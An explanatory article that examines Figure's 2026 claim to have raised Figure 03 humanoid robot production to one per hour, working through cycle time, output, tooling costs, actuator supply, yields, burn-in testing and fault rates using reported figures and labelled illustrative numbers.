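# Figure's 2026 increase in Figure 03 humanoid robot production to one per hour

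## What Figure announced, and the terms needed to read it

Figure is a company in San Jose, California, that builds humanoid robots, which have two legs, two arms and roughly the proportions of a person. Brett Adcock founded it in 2022 and is its chief executive. The company wants its robots to be general-purpose, meaning that one machine could do many kinds of work in factories, warehouses and homes. According to IEEE Entrepreneurship's *Figure Promises First General-Purpose Humanoid Robot*, more than 40 engineers joined in one early year, from Boston Dynamics, Tesla and Waymo among others. In September 2025, the company announced a funding round of more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion (Figure, 2025).

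Adcock came to robotics from business rather than engineering. He co-founded the online recruitment marketplace Vettery in 2013 and the electric air taxi maker Archer Aviation in 2018, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). He often announces Figure's news himself on X.

Figure unveiled the Figure 03, its third-generation humanoid robot, in October 2025. The company said it had completely redesigned the robot for home use, mass production and Helix, its AI model, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movement. The robot is covered in washable textiles over foam padding, has a camera in each palm, and charges wirelessly through its feet when it steps onto a stand. Its fingertip sensors can detect a force as small as three grams. Figure assembles the robot at BotQ, its California factory, which it announced in March 2025.

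### The post of 29 April 2026

On 29 April 2026, Figure published a post titled *Ramping Figure 03 Production* on its website. The company said BotQ had gone from making one Figure 03 a day to one an hour. It called this a 24-fold improvement in throughput, achieved in under 120 days, which would put the one-a-day pace at about the start of the year. It also said it had delivered more than 350 of the robots.

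Figure describes the hourly rate in more than one way in its post. The opening paragraph describes the company as "increasing our production rate" to one robot an hour, and the conclusion refers to robots coming off the line "at our new hourly cadence". Both phrases suggest that the factory routinely makes a robot every hour. In the passage on manufacturing, Figure makes the narrower claim that it has "successfully demonstrated the one robot per hour cycle time" that its production targets require, and adds that it will keep optimizing. Cycle time is the interval between finished robots while the line is running, and a company can demonstrate one in an afternoon. Figure does not say in the post how long BotQ held that pace or how many robots it made during the run.

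Press coverage followed the bolder wording. The next day, eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone* (2026) described a factory that "now pumps out a new robot every hour". This describes steady production, which the sentence about a demonstrated cycle time does not support.

The count of 350 is a running total that can't be derived from the hourly rate. A line finishing one robot every hour around the clock would make 350 in under 15 days, while a line making one a day would need most of a year. Figure's actual rate was somewhere between the two. In *This Humanoid Robot Maker Is Doubling Deliveries Every Month*, the technology journalist John Koetsier estimated that Figure shipped roughly 150 robots in all of 2025, then about 60 in February 2026 (two a day) and 120 in March (four a day). He thought April might bring 240. Even without January, that adds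 up to 570, far more than the "over 350" Figure reported at the end of April. Either April fell short of the projection, the estimates are too high, or many of the 2025 shipments were of the older Figure 02. The estimates still suggest that production was speeding up quickly but averaged well below 24 robots a day as late as March.

### The ladder video and the August reports

Many readers first saw these production figures in August, alongside news of a ladder-climbing demonstration. On about 1 August 2026 Adcock posted a video on X of a Figure 03 gripping a short ladder and climbing it slowly, with the words "F.03 can now climb a ladder, fully autonomous." Ladders are hard for a humanoid because its arms must carry load along with its legs, and it must judge where the rungs are and keep its balance as its weight shifts between holds. TechRepublic's *Figure 03 Humanoid Robot Climbs Ladder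 Autonomously in New Demo* (2026) reported Figure's account that the robot used Helix, with no remote control or scripted sequence, and noted that the company had published neither success rates nor test conditions. Humanoid.guide's *Figure 03 demonstrates autonomous ladder climbing in video* reported that nobody had independently verified the demonstration and that Figure had not disclosed which control software the robot used in the clip. It added that a single video does not show whether the robot can repeat the climb, what happens when it slips, how much it can carry, or whether Figure had arranged the ladder and its surroundings to suit the test. The Polish technology site GeekWeek presented the climb as a first in the history of robotics. The footage is good evidence only that a Figure 03 climbed one ladder at least once.

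The production figures appeared as background. On 4 August GeekWeek's *Przełom w robotyce. Robot humanoidalny wspina się po drabinie* reported that Figure had recently decided to increase production from one robot a day to one an hour, and gave the count of more than 350. Humanoid.guide repeated the numbers as something the company had "recently said", but added "if accurate". TechRepublic's article of 10 August, first published on its sister site eWeek, also introduced them with "recently". Its author, Aminu Abdullahi, had written eWeek's report on the same announcement in April.

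The most likely reason for the mix-up is the April post itself. Its second half describes an upgrade to System 0, the part of Helix that controls the whole body in motion. System 0 had previously relied only on the robot's sense of its own joints and balance. The upgrade added camera images, so the robot can see a step before putting a foot on it. Reporters who wanted to explain how a robot might climb a ladder turned to that upgrade, and the production numbers were a few paragraphs above it. The upgrade is less closely connected to ladder climbing than the August articles suggest. In April, Figure wrote of stairs, ramps and uneven terrain, and called stairs only the first use, but did not list ladder climbing.

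By August, the announced rate was three months old and the count of 350 robots was out of date, because BotQ had kept making them. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*, reported that Figure had built its 1,000th Figure 03 by early November. The roughly 650 additional robots took more than six months, counted from the end of April. Using 350 as the total for August would make it seem that they took only three.

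### Rates, totals and capacity

The announcement and the reports on it use several production terms that sound alike but measure different things. Suppose a factory has a line of 40 workstations, and the slowest needs an hour to do its work. (These numbers are invented and do not describe BotQ.) Robots move from station to station, one behind another. Once the line is full, a finished robot leaves the last station every hour. This one-hour interval is the cycle time, and the slowest station alone determines it. If the other 39 worked twice as fast, robots would still come out an hour apart.

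A cycle time of an hour means that the line finishes a robot every hour, although each robot takes much longer to build. If each robot spends about an hour at each of the line's 40 stations, it takes about 40 working hours, or five eight-hour shifts, to pass through. The line keeps up the hourly pace by holding 40 robots at once, each at a different stage. A company can also reach an hourly cycle time briefly without being able to sustain it. If workers have stocked enough motors and batteries beforehand, final assembly can run for a day or a week at a pace that the lines making those parts could not match.

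Output is the number of robots a factory finishes over a calendar period, including any time the line is stopped. The imaginary line finishes eight robots in an eight-hour shift, or six if its slowest station breaks down for two hours. It finishes 24 in a day only if it runs through all three shifts without stopping. Cycle time doesn't account for the nights, weekends, missing parts and repairs that reduce output.

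Figure's improvement is 24-fold only if the line runs around the clock, because "one a day" counts robots over a calendar day, whatever hours the staff worked, while "one an hour" is a cycle time. On a single eight-hour shift, going from one robot a day to one an hour raises output eightfold, which is still a large gain in four months. Figure's post does not state how many hours a day BotQ works. One clue is in Traders Union's *Brett Adcock*, a report on the company's next model, which says Adcock spoke of a pace of one robot an hour while Figure was aiming for 55 robots that week. At that pace, 55 robots take 55 of the week's 168 hours.

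Capacity is the number of units that a line could make in a year under stated working hours. It depends on those assumed hours as much as on machinery, since a second shift doubles a factory's capacity without making any station faster. A company can also quote a capacity long before it has any output. Figure has said that BotQ's first production line can make up to 12,000 humanoids a year. The Robot Report's *Figure AI unveils BotQ high-volume humanoid manufacturing facility* (2025) gave that number in March, seven months before the company showed the Figure 03 to the public. It was a design capacity rather than a count of robots built, and later articles that call the factory "rated" for 12,000 repeat it.

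A Figure 03 counts as finished once it passes the end-of-line test, a set of checks it must complete before leaving the factory. First-pass yield is the share of units that pass a test at the first attempt, without repair or rework. Figure gave its end-of-line first-pass yield in April as over 80%. eWeek explained the number as "basically the percentage of robots that pass final inspection", but it counts only those that pass at the first attempt. A robot that fails, gets a new part and then passes still counts toward output, so a yield of 80% does not mean that Figure scraps one robot in five.

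A low first-pass yield adds time and labour, however. If eight robots reach the test in a shift and 80% of them pass, six or seven are ready and the rest need repair. If repairs don't keep pace with the line, faulty robots pile up and output falls behind. A company could also count a robot as finished either when it leaves the last assembly station or when it is signed off. With one robot in five failing its first test, the two methods would give different production rates over a short run. Figure does not specify in its post which one its hourly rate refers to.

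Figure counts a robot as delivered when the factory hands it over, even if the recipient is another team within the company. This is broader than what most readers picture when a carmaker reports deliveries, which is customers receiving cars. In the April post, Figure said that robots leaving BotQ go to internal research and development, data collection, work on getting robots to do housework from start to finish, and the development of commercial uses. Research and data collection are Figure's own activities, and even a robot in the commercial group may be helping engineers prepare for a customer who has yet to receive one.

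"Deployed" means working at a customer's site or in a home. A robot that goes from BotQ to a team of Figure engineers is delivered that day but may never be deployed. Figure uses the word more loosely. In the same post, it wrote of deploying robots "into the real world" and of deploying new software to the whole fleet. The company said how many robots it had delivered by the end of April, but not how many were working with customers or in homes.

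## How BotQ turns parts into robots

The work behind the hourly pace began with the robot's design. After building its second-generation robot, Figure 02, the company timed every process from making individual parts to final assembly. In *BotQ*, the March 2025 post that announced the factory, Figure attributed long assembly times mainly to the number of parts and the slow methods of making them. It redesigned the robot to use fewer parts that could be made faster.

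### From machined parts to moulded ones

Figure built the 02 as a prototype, largely by CNC (computer numerical control) machining, in which a computer-guided cutter carves each part from a solid block. CNC suits prototypes because it is accurate and engineers can change a part by editing a file. But it is slow, and some parts spent more than a week on the machine.

At that speed, making a robot an hour would take an enormous machine shop. A part that needs a week of cutting occupies a machine for 168 hours, so making just that one part every hour would take 168 machines running day and night.

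For the Figure 03, the company switched to processes that shape each part with a tool made for that part. Injection moulding forces molten plastic into a steel mould, and die casting does the same with molten metal. In metal injection moulding, a machine moulds a paste of metal powder and binder, and a furnace then removes the binder and fuses the powder into solid metal. Stamping presses sheet metal into shape between two dies.

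Figure said parts that once took over a week to make now take under 20 seconds. At that speed, a press could make enough of one part for 1,000 robots in less than six hours. The 20 seconds presumably cover only the shaping, since a part made from metal powder still needs hours in a furnace, although a furnace can hold many parts at once. The time also excludes making the mould, which commonly takes weeks or months.

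The engineers also reduced the number of parts. Replacing two parts with a single casting removes the work of aligning them, fastening them and checking the result. Figure said in October 2025 that it had redesigned nearly every component and cut any that the robot could do without. The textile covering also replaced hard machined parts. The battery pack stores energy and absorbs impact when the robot falls. Its enclosure combines stamped steel, die-cast aluminium and structural adhesive, according to a Humanoid.guide specification sheet labelled "Not verified".

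Figure may still machine some parts. The German technology site Heise reported in *Figure AI builds BotQ factory for mass production of humanoid robots* that Figure no longer mills individual parts. Figure itself made a weaker claim, saying that the new robot "relies heavily" on tooled processes and that CNC machining is still valuable for parts that need very tight tolerances.

### Why moulds pay off only in volume

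A mould is expensive because a toolmaker has to cut it precisely from hard steel, and it can make only one design. Once the mould is made, each part costs little more than the material and a few seconds on a press. Switching to moulds therefore saves money only if the company makes enough parts before it changes the design.

Take an illustrative part (the prices are invented). Machining it costs $200 each time. A mould for it costs $60,000, after which each part costs $5. Every moulded part saves $195, so the company recovers the price of the mould after about 308 parts:

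break-even number = cost of the tool ÷ saving per part = $60,000 ÷ $195 ≈ 308

If each robot needs one of these parts, each part costs $605, including its share of the mould, in a run of 100 robots, $65 in a run of 1,000, and $10 in a run of 12,000. For 100 robots, continuing to machine the part would have been cheaper.

Figure expected to earn back the cost of its tooling quickly, given its planned volumes "for 2025 and beyond". But John Koetsier estimates that it built only about 150 robots in 2025, too few to have paid for the mould in the example. The roughly 1,000 robots Figure had built by November 2026 would have paid for it three times over.

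The product cycle also limits the payback on moulds. In a March 2025 talk, transcribed in Coconote's *Humanoid Robots Revolutionizing Industries*, Adcock said Figure designs a new hardware platform every 12 to 18 months. Koetsier reported that the company had fully designed the Figure 04 by early November 2026, 13 months after it unveiled the Figure 03. Unless the two robots share parts, Figure has to recover the cost of the Figure 03 moulds before production switches to the Figure 04. Figure has not said how many parts they share.

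### What the 90% cost reduction measures

According to Koetsier, Adcock announced at a company meeting in early November 2026 that the Figure 03 costs 90% less than its predecessor, the Figure 02. Adcock had already called the Figure 03 "90% cheaper" in the March 2025 talk, when the company had finished the design but had not started production. Ray Data Co's *Moonshots EP 156* (2025), a summary of that talk, also uses the Figure 02 as the baseline. Metatrends' *Figure’s General Purpose Robot*, from Peter Diamandis's newsletter, lists a 90% reduction in manufacturing cost among the changes from the second robot to the third. Diamandis wrote it after visiting the company in early 2026. He interviewed Adcock on stage at the 2025 talk, and his fund Bold Capital was an early investor in Figure.

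Sourcery's *First-Ever Full Tour of Figure's Humanoid HQ*, a report on a 2026 visit guided by Adcock, instead compares the Figure 03 with the Figure 01, the company's first robot. According to the report, the Figure 01 cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the Figure 03 costs roughly 90% less, "well under $100,000". Both comparisons could be true if the Figure 01 and Figure 02 cost about the same, but Figure has published no cost for the Figure 02. On balance, the evidence favours the Figure 02 as the baseline, though the only dollar amounts come from the comparison with the Figure 01.

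Either way, the baseline is a robot that Figure made in small numbers by slow methods, and almost any design meant for mass production would be far cheaper. The percentage also can't result from the increase to one robot an hour, since Adcock was using it a year earlier, when it was an estimate based on the design. Figure may since have confirmed it with real production costs, but it hasn't published a breakdown.

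A breakdown would matter because the size of the reduction depends on whether the cost includes tooling. In the mould example, the cost of the part falls from $200 to $5 if the company leaves out the mould, a reduction of more than 97%. If it spreads the cost of the mould over 1,000 robots, the part costs $65, a reduction of about two-thirds. The result also depends on whether the company counts labour, repairs and the factory itself.

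In the March 2025 talk, Adcock reaffirmed an even lower target price of $20,000 to $30,000 per robot at high volume, based on a line-by-line review of the robot's materials. If a Figure 03 cost $30,000 to build and the 90% cost reduction were exact, the Figure 02 would have cost $300,000.

### What Figure makes and what it buys

Carmakers can order a complete seat or gearbox from a specialist, but Adcock said in the talk that humanoid makers have no such suppliers for motors, actuators, sensors or battery systems. Figure therefore designed almost all of the robot itself, and it assembles the actuators, hands, battery packs and finished robot in its own factory. An actuator, the unit that moves a joint, combines a motor with a gearbox that reduces the motor's speed and increases its turning force.

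Figure buys most of the pieces that go into these assemblies. It counted more than three dozen categories of purchased goods, including motor windings, flexible screens and precision optics. Diamandis overstated the company's role when he wrote in Metatrends that it manufactures "everything". Figure's description of its battery work, for example, mentions testing cells and building them into packs, but not making them.

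Figure said it avoided contract manufacturers so that it could control quality and change designs quickly. Diamandis added that a company whose purchased motor fails in the field has to wait for the vendor to fix it. For the fingertip sensors, Figure first surveyed those on the market, concluded that none would survive real use, and developed its own.

*Figure's Vertical Integration Enables Rapid Iteration*, a note from the investment research firm Sacra, supports the argument with Figure's work at a BMW car plant. The robots loaded more than 90,000 parts there over more than 1,250 hours, and the electronics in the forearm and wrist proved a major point of failure. Figure then reworked the wrist for the Figure 03. Sacra argues that outsourcing would have slowed each step from the failure to the change on the production line. The case is clearer evidence for designing the wrist in-house than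 for assembling it in-house, because Figure made the change between two generations of robot, when an outside manufacturer would have needed new instructions anyway.

A drawback of in-house assembly is that Figure has to bring several production lines up to speed at once. If it runs short of hands, it can't finish robots, even if it has plenty of batteries. An outside supplier would have taken on some of the work of increasing hand production, but Figure would still have had to wait for the hands.

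By April 2026, Figure had qualified hundreds of parts suppliers against "incoming inspection criteria", the checks a part must pass before it enters the building. Qualifying a supplier generally involves measuring sample parts against the drawings and approving volume orders only once the samples pass. Figure called better supplier quality the first step in raising its yields. It has not said how many suppliers it rejected or how long qualification took.

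Parts have to arrive on time as well as meet quality standards. If 300 suppliers each have a 99% chance of delivering on time in a given week, independently of one another, the chance that all 300 do so is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A factory with no stock would be short of something almost every week, so it has to keep extra parts in stock, and more of them as production speeds up.

Figure hasn't named its suppliers, which it calls a global network. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock says Figure 4 will be the 'iPhone one moment'* (2026), Adcock said the company takes no designs from Chinese suppliers. The statement covers only designs, so Figure could still buy parts from China that it had designed itself.

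### An actuator every two minutes

Actuators are the most demanding part of building one robot an hour, because each robot needs so many. In March 2025, Figure said its supply chain could grow to 100,000 robots or 3,000,000 actuators within four years, which works out to 30 actuators per robot. At one robot an hour, the factory needs 30 actuators an hour, or one every two minutes.

The number of motors per robot may be higher. Adcock said roughly 40 during the Sourcery tour, which would mean one motor every 90 seconds. Figure's lower planning number may exclude the small motors in the hands, which it treats as a separate assembly.

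The 30 actuators in each robot also come in more than 10 versions, because a knee needs much more force than a wrist. A shortage of any one version prevents the factory from finishing the robot. The factory can either give each version its own equipment or take time to switch shared equipment between versions.

Actuator production has some slack because the actuator line can run for longer than the final assembly line. Traders Union reported a target of 55 robots a week, which would require 1,650 actuators. An actuator line running day and night could supply them by making one every six minutes.

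The totals for April 2026 suggest that actuators were in shorter supply than batteries. By then, Figure had delivered more than 350 robots, shipped over 500 battery packs and produced over 9,000 actuators. That is about 150 more packs than robots, enough for 150 hours of final assembly at one robot an hour. But 350 robots would need 10,500 actuators at 30 each, more than Figure reported producing.

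Some of the difference must come from how Figure counts. It may have rounded the 9,000 down heavily, counted only recent production, or built robots with fewer actuators than planned. Still, there is no sign in the numbers of a large stock of finished actuators. Without that stock, final assembly could have kept up an hourly pace for long only if the actuator line was making an actuator about every two minutes.

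The next robot could make this harder. At the November 2026 meeting, Adcock presented a new hand with more actuators than an entire robot, according to Koetsier. If each hand on a future model needs more than 30 actuators, each robot will need more than 60 for its hands alone.

### The plant and its software

BotQ, short for "robot HQ", is on Figure's campus in San Jose, next door to the main engineering building. Workers there build heads, arms, legs, hands, torsos and batteries and assemble them into robots. Figure published a floor plan with the March 2025 announcement, but the announcement's text did not give the floor area or the number of stations.

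The number of production lines at BotQ depends on what counts as a line. In 2025 Figure described a "first generation manufacturing line", and in 2026 it described "dedicated lines for all critical modules", such as the battery line. In Metatrends, Diamandis reported four production lines. These could be one line for each of the things Figure assembles in-house: actuators, hands, batteries and whole robots. They could also be four parallel lines for whole robots. Diamandis's figure for the plant's eventual capacity, 50,000 robots a year, fits the second reading because it is about four times the 12,000 a year Figure gave for its first line. Four parallel lines could together finish a robot every hour if each finished one every four hours.

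By April 2026, the plant had more than 150 networked workstations. They serve all the lines, so most of them may handle actuators, hands or battery packs rather than whole robots. If each station needs one person, running 150 stations day and night takes about 630 people working 40 hours a week (150 × 168 ÷ 40). Sourcery put the staff of the entire company, including its engineers and AI researchers, at roughly 500. Figure therefore did not have enough people to run every station around the clock in the spring of 2026, unless it used contract workers or some stations ran unattended.

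The stations run on a manufacturing execution system (MES) that Figure wrote itself and calls the backbone of its manufacturing. In a typical MES, a worker scans an actuator's serial number, and the software checks that the actuator is the right version for the joint and has passed its own test. The software then shows the worker the next step and stores the result. Figure's system also collects data from networked equipment, tracks the flow of work and records which parts went into each robot (its "genealogy").

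If a batch of gearboxes turns out to be faulty, engineers can use the genealogy to find every robot that contains one and repair only those robots. Without it, they would have to open up the whole fleet.

Figure added three more systems alongside the MES. Product lifecycle management software stores the current version of every design, so workers don't build from an outdated one. Enterprise resource planning software handles orders and purchasing, and warehouse management software tracks where each part is stored.

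### Two jobs for machines

People still do much of the assembly. Figure and Heise's article both describe a mix of automated and manual work, although Heise's caption for a picture of BotQ refers to a "largely automated process". Figure said it chose which steps to automate based on measures such as quality and speed.

Greasing the gearboxes in the actuators is an example of how automation can improve quality. Too little grease lets the gears wear out, while too much creates drag and can leak onto other parts. A worker with a grease gun applies a slightly different amount each time, in a slightly different place. Figure said an automated dispenser controls the amount and location far more accurately. Each robot has 30 gearboxes, so if a worker greased one in 100 incorrectly, about a quarter of robots would have at least one bad joint.

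Figure automated the testing of battery cells to speed it up. A robot picks up, scans and tests every cell, then loads it for assembly into a pack. This is apparently an ordinary industrial robot, as Figure discusses its humanoids separately. The test matters because one weak cell can limit the whole pack. Sourcery reported that a custom machine also balances the cells' voltages.

The robot's battery pack stores 2.25 kilowatt-hours. Figure has not said how many cells it contains, but a pack made from a common type of cylindrical cell, which holds about 18 watt-hours, would need 125. Building one pack an hour would then mean testing a cell every 29 seconds. A person could do this for a while but would struggle to do it all day without mistakes.

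### How many robots are in the factory at once

A faster factory also has more unfinished robots on its floor. The relationship is Little's law, named after the American researcher John Little, who published a proof of it in 1961:

units in progress = output rate × time in the factory

The law holds for long-run averages in any process where things leave about as fast as they arrive. If a factory finishes eight robots a day and each spends seven days inside, it has an average of 56 robots in progress.

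Figure hasn't published how long a robot takes from the first station to the end of testing, so the times in the table are assumptions. The rates range from one robot a day, where Figure began, to one an hour around the clock. The second row matches the pace Adcock gave in February 2026, which TBPN Digest reported as one robot every three hours. On an eight-hour shift, that makes between two and three a day, or about 53 in 20 working days. Koetsier's estimate for the month is close to this, at 60, which suggests that Adcock's figure applied to working hours rather than the whole day.

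| Robots finished | 3 days in the factory | 7 days | 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a day | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| 3 a day (one every three hours, about one shift) | 9 | 21 | 42 |
| 8 a day (one an hour, one shift) | 24 | 56 | 112 |
| 24 a day (one an hour, around the clock) | 72 | 168 | 336 |

If a robot took seven days to build, going from one a day to 24 a day would require Figure to have 161 more unfinished robots on its floor at any time, and to buy the parts for them in addition to those it finishes. Battery packs set aside for unfinished robots may explain some of the 150 or so packs that Figure had shipped beyond its count of delivered robots, although others may have been spares.

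By the same law, repair delays increase the number of unfinished robots in the factory. If one robot in five needs a repair that takes three extra days, the average time in the factory rises by 0.6 days. At 24 robots a day, that adds about 14 unfinished robots. A fault that only the final test can detect is worse, because every robot further back in the line may already have it. With 168 robots in progress, Figure could lose a week's production repairing them all. Figure can reduce both risks by catching bad parts early and shortening the time each robot spends in the factory.

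### Whether humanoids work on the line

In March 2025, Figure promised that its humanoids would help build other humanoids that year. They were to assemble important components and carry materials between stations, so that BotQ would not need fixed conveyors. The Robot Report and Heise both reported the 2025 date.

There is no good evidence that humanoids started working on BotQ's lines on schedule, or that they have since. Figure's October 2025 post on the Figure 03 described BotQ without mentioning humanoids on the line. Diamandis, who visited in early 2026, wrote that they would join the lines "this year", meaning 2026. The April 2026 post does not include BotQ among the places its robots go. During the Sourcery tour, Adcock said that a factory in which only robots build robots would come eventually. Figure may have tried humanoids at a station or two without announcing it. But a regular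 role in production would be valuable publicity for a company that sells factory labour, so Figure's silence is evidence that they don't have one.

Despite the delay, the robots have done some factory work. At BMW, they placed sheet metal on fixtures, a task similar to the material handling Figure had in mind for BotQ. Assembling an actuator is harder because it involves small parts and tight fits.

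Diamandis expects that using humanoids to build humanoids will speed up production dramatically, because better robots would build the next ones faster. For that to happen, the robots would have to take over the slowest station on the line and work faster there than a person can. Having them carry parts between stations would save Figure wages, but it would speed up production only if stations had been waiting for parts.

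## How the robots are inspected and tested, and how many pass first time

In April 2026, Figure called yields and cycle times the largest fundamental challenge in raising production. It checks the robots at every stage, because a fault usually costs more to fix the later someone finds it. When an actuator fails on the test bench, a worker sets it aside and picks up another, but when one fails in a finished robot's leg, someone has to open the leg, replace the actuator, recalibrate the joint and test the robot again.

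### From incoming parts to the finished robot

The checks begin with suppliers' parts. Measuring a sample from each delivery is quick but misses many defects. If 1% of the gears in a large delivery are bad and an inspector measures 50, there is about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that all 50 are good and the bad gears get through. Measuring every part would catch more, but some flaws, such as a weak connection inside a motor, may appear only when the part is running.

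BotQ has more than 50 inspection points along its production lines, which are meant to let only good subassemblies move on. Figure hasn't listed them. In factories of this kind, an inspection point might be a camera that checks whether a connector is fully seated, or a bench that spins an actuator and measures the current it draws. The factory's manufacturing execution system (MES) stores the test data for every component.

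Each finished robot must then pass more than 80 functional tests before Figure signs it off. A functional test might involve commanding an elbow to bend to 90 degrees and measuring where it stops. Figure also stresses several limbs at once, which can expose faults that single-joint tests miss. For example, when both legs and both arms draw high current together, the battery voltage dips, and a poor cable or weak controller may cut out.

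Passing these tests shows that a robot works but does not show that it is safe around people. Modern Robotics & A.I. noted that Figure faces a lawsuit over safety.

### Burn-in and early failures

The testing includes burn-in, in which the robot exercises hard for long enough to expose hidden flaws. Figure's robots squat, do shoulder presses and jog, repeating the movements thousands of times. Squats load the hips, knees and ankles, and presses load the shoulders and elbows. The impact of each jogging step can shake a loose connector free.

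Often, a few new machines leave assembly with a flaw, such as a cracked solder joint, a pinched wire or a loose screw. These tend to break down within hours of hard use, while the rest may run for months. The failure rate falls as the flawed machines drop out, then rises much later when gears and bearings wear out. Engineers call the graph of this rate the bathtub curve because it is high at both ends and low in the middle.

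Suppose 64 robots in a hypothetical batch of 1,000 have a hidden flaw. In every ten hours of exercise, half of the remaining flawed robots fail, and so does one in 200 of the sound ones, for unrelated reasons. Failures fall from about 37 in the first ten hours (32 flawed robots and five sound ones) to about seven in the fifth ten-hour period. A burn-in of 20 hours would catch 48 of the flawed robots, and another 30 hours would catch only 14 more. At some point, it makes more sense to ship the robots and repair the few that fail later.

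Burn-in also takes up space. If a squat takes four seconds, 3,000 squats take three hours and 20 minutes. If all the tests together take eight hours, a factory that finishes a robot every hour needs room to test eight at once. Figure has not published how long its tests take.

A few thousand steps use up little of a robot's life, so burn-in can't show when its joints will wear out. To find that out, Figure set up a reliability team at BotQ that runs highly accelerated life tests, using high-temperature ovens, actuator testers and equipment for analysing failed parts. These tests age a sample of parts faster than normal use would. A common but rough rule of thumb for electronics is that every extra 10°C halves a component's life, so a circuit board running 30°C hotter than usual ages about eight times as fast. The rule doesn't apply to gear wear, which engineers test with heavier loads and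 more cycles. The team passes its findings to the robot's designers.

### Why 99% is not enough

Figure's April 2026 yields were over 80% for finished robots at the end of the line and 99.3% for battery packs. The difference is large, but a robot also has many more parts that can fail. Small losses multiply when a product has to get through many steps. If it goes through 50 steps, and each passes 99.5% of units independently of the others, the share that passes all 50 is:

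0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78, or 78%

If each step passes 99%, the result falls to 61%. If each passes 99.9%, it rises to 95%.

If all 80 functional tests were equally hard and independent, Figure's yield of 80% would mean that a robot passed each test 99.7% of the time, or failed about one test in 360. Real tests aren't independent, since one bad cable can make a robot fail several at once, but the calculation shows how few faults are enough to reduce the yield to 80%.

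Each robot needs about 30 actuators, so even a low defect rate among them can make many robots fail. If 99.3% of the actuators reaching final assembly work, the same share as for battery packs at their first test, the chance that all 30 in a robot work is 0.993³⁰, or about 81%. Bad actuators alone could then account for nearly all of the robots that fail at the end of the line. Figure gave a production total for actuators in April, but no yield.

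Figure had shipped just over 500 battery packs, and at a 99.3% first-pass rate only three or four of those would have failed their first test. With so few packs, a single bad batch of cells could noticeably change the percentage.

Car factories also track first-pass yield, often calling it "first time through", and electronics makers track it for circuit boards. Comparing their percentages with Figure's would be misleading without knowing how many tests each product faces and how strict they are. A product that faced only ten tests, and passed each as reliably as in the Figure example, would have a yield of 97%. A factory can also raise its yield by making the tests easier.

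The 80% also leaves out repairs made earlier in the build. If a worker replaces a bad wrist at an inspection point and the finished robot then passes every test, it counts as a first-time pass. If 78% of robots got through the inspection points without a repair, as in the 50-step example, and 80% of those then passed the final tests, only about 62% would have needed no repair at any stage. It is also unclear whether a robot that passes its functional tests but breaks down during burn-in counts as a failure in Figure's yield.

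### The cost of rework

At a yield of 80%, a line that finishes a robot every hour sends one to repair every five hours on average. If diagnosis and repair take six hours of a technician's time, the factory needs an average of 1.2 technicians working while the line runs. Running the line around the clock would take about five full-time technicians.

Retesting may be a bigger constraint. If repaired robots repeat the full set of tests, and 80% of robots pass each round, the average robot needs 1.25 rounds. A test area that can handle only one robot an hour would then sign off 0.8 an hour, or about 19 a day instead of 24. Assembly could still finish one robot an hour while the queue for testing grew. To sign off one robot an hour, Figure would need 25% more testing space and equipment.

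Figure had presumably repaired many robots by April. If the yield had been 80% from the start, about 70 of the first 350 would have failed their first test. The real number was probably higher, because the company said the yield was "now" over 80% and improving weekly.

No later yield appears to be public. Koetsier's list of announcements from the November company meeting includes the 1,000th Figure 03 and its lower cost, but no yield. The yield may well have risen since April, though each further gain is harder. In the example with 80 equal tests, raising it from 80% to 95% would require cutting the failure rate per test from about one in 360 to one in 1,560. Every new part or supplier can also introduce new faults.

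### Fault rates across three generations

A robot that passes every test can still break down at work. In a spring 2026 interview reported in Sourcery's *Brett Adcock, CEO of Figure*, Adcock said the Figure 01 ran for about an hour before a fault and the Figure 02 had one about once a day. The report describes Figure 03 faults "across the fleet" as weekly rather than daily.

That probably means about one fault a week for each robot, rather than one in the whole fleet. If the 350 robots in use had only one fault a week between them, the average robot would run for almost seven years between faults. This is hard to believe, especially since Adcock also said the total number of faults was rising as the fleet grew. At one fault a week for each robot, a fleet of 350 would have 50 faults a day, and a fleet of 1,000 would have about 143.

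Figure may have built its 1,000th robot earlier than Koetsier's November report suggests. Schock (2026) wrote in *Dauerläufer 🤖 Figure 03* that the company had reportedly built it in July. If so, Figure took about three months, rather than more than six, to build the 650 or so robots that followed the April announcement.

Going by Adcock's numbers, the robots seem to have become much more reliable with each generation, but the size of the improvement depends on how long they run each day. The Figure 02 worked ten-hour shifts at BMW. On that schedule, a robot with one fault a day would run for about ten hours between faults, ten times as long as the Figure 01. Going from daily to weekly faults would make that time another five to seven times longer, depending on whether the robot works at weekends. Adcock also did not define a fault, and a program that needs restarting is a much smaller problem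 for a customer than a broken knee.

Adcock wants a home robot to work seven to ten hours every day without failures or human help. A robot that averages one fault a week falls far short of that. If faults occur at random, it has about an 87% chance of getting through a given day without one, but only about a 1% chance of getting through a month.

However, Figure has written software it calls "fallback ladders", which lets a robot recover safely from a minor fault or keep working at reduced performance. A robot with an overheating knee motor might first walk more slowly, then stand still until the motor cools, and call for help only if that fails.

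Customers care more about how often a person has to step in. At BMW, Figure counted the times someone had to pause or reset the robot, which it called "interventions", and aimed for none per shift. It also aimed to place more than 99% of parts correctly. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives both targets, but not how often the robots met them.

### Repairs and recalls

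Rare faults show up sooner in a larger fleet. If a fault occurs on average once in 10,000 hours of running, ten robots working eight hours a day would take an average of 125 days to produce it, while 350 robots would take less than four. In April, Figure said that running more robots for longer had exposed failures "invisible at a smaller scale". It claimed that it had already dealt with the frequent problems and was working on rare ones, but it published no fault counts for either.

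Figure has built an alert and diagnostic system that it says can trace a problem to its cause in minutes. Another system tracks each robot's health and location. For repairs, the company wrote its own field-service software and made tools for working on the Figure 03 at headquarters, at customers' sites and in homes. Engineers use records of these failures to revise the hardware.

One such revision was to the forearm, the part of the Figure 02 that failed most often at BMW. Figure reported minimal hardware failures there otherwise. The forearm had to fit three directions of wrist movement into a small space without overheating. A circuit board inside it passed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors, over cables that flexed as the arm moved. For the Figure 03, engineers removed both the board and the moving cables, so each motor controller now communicates directly with the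 main computer. The new wrist has fewer parts that can fail, but Figure has not published failure rates showing how much the change helped.

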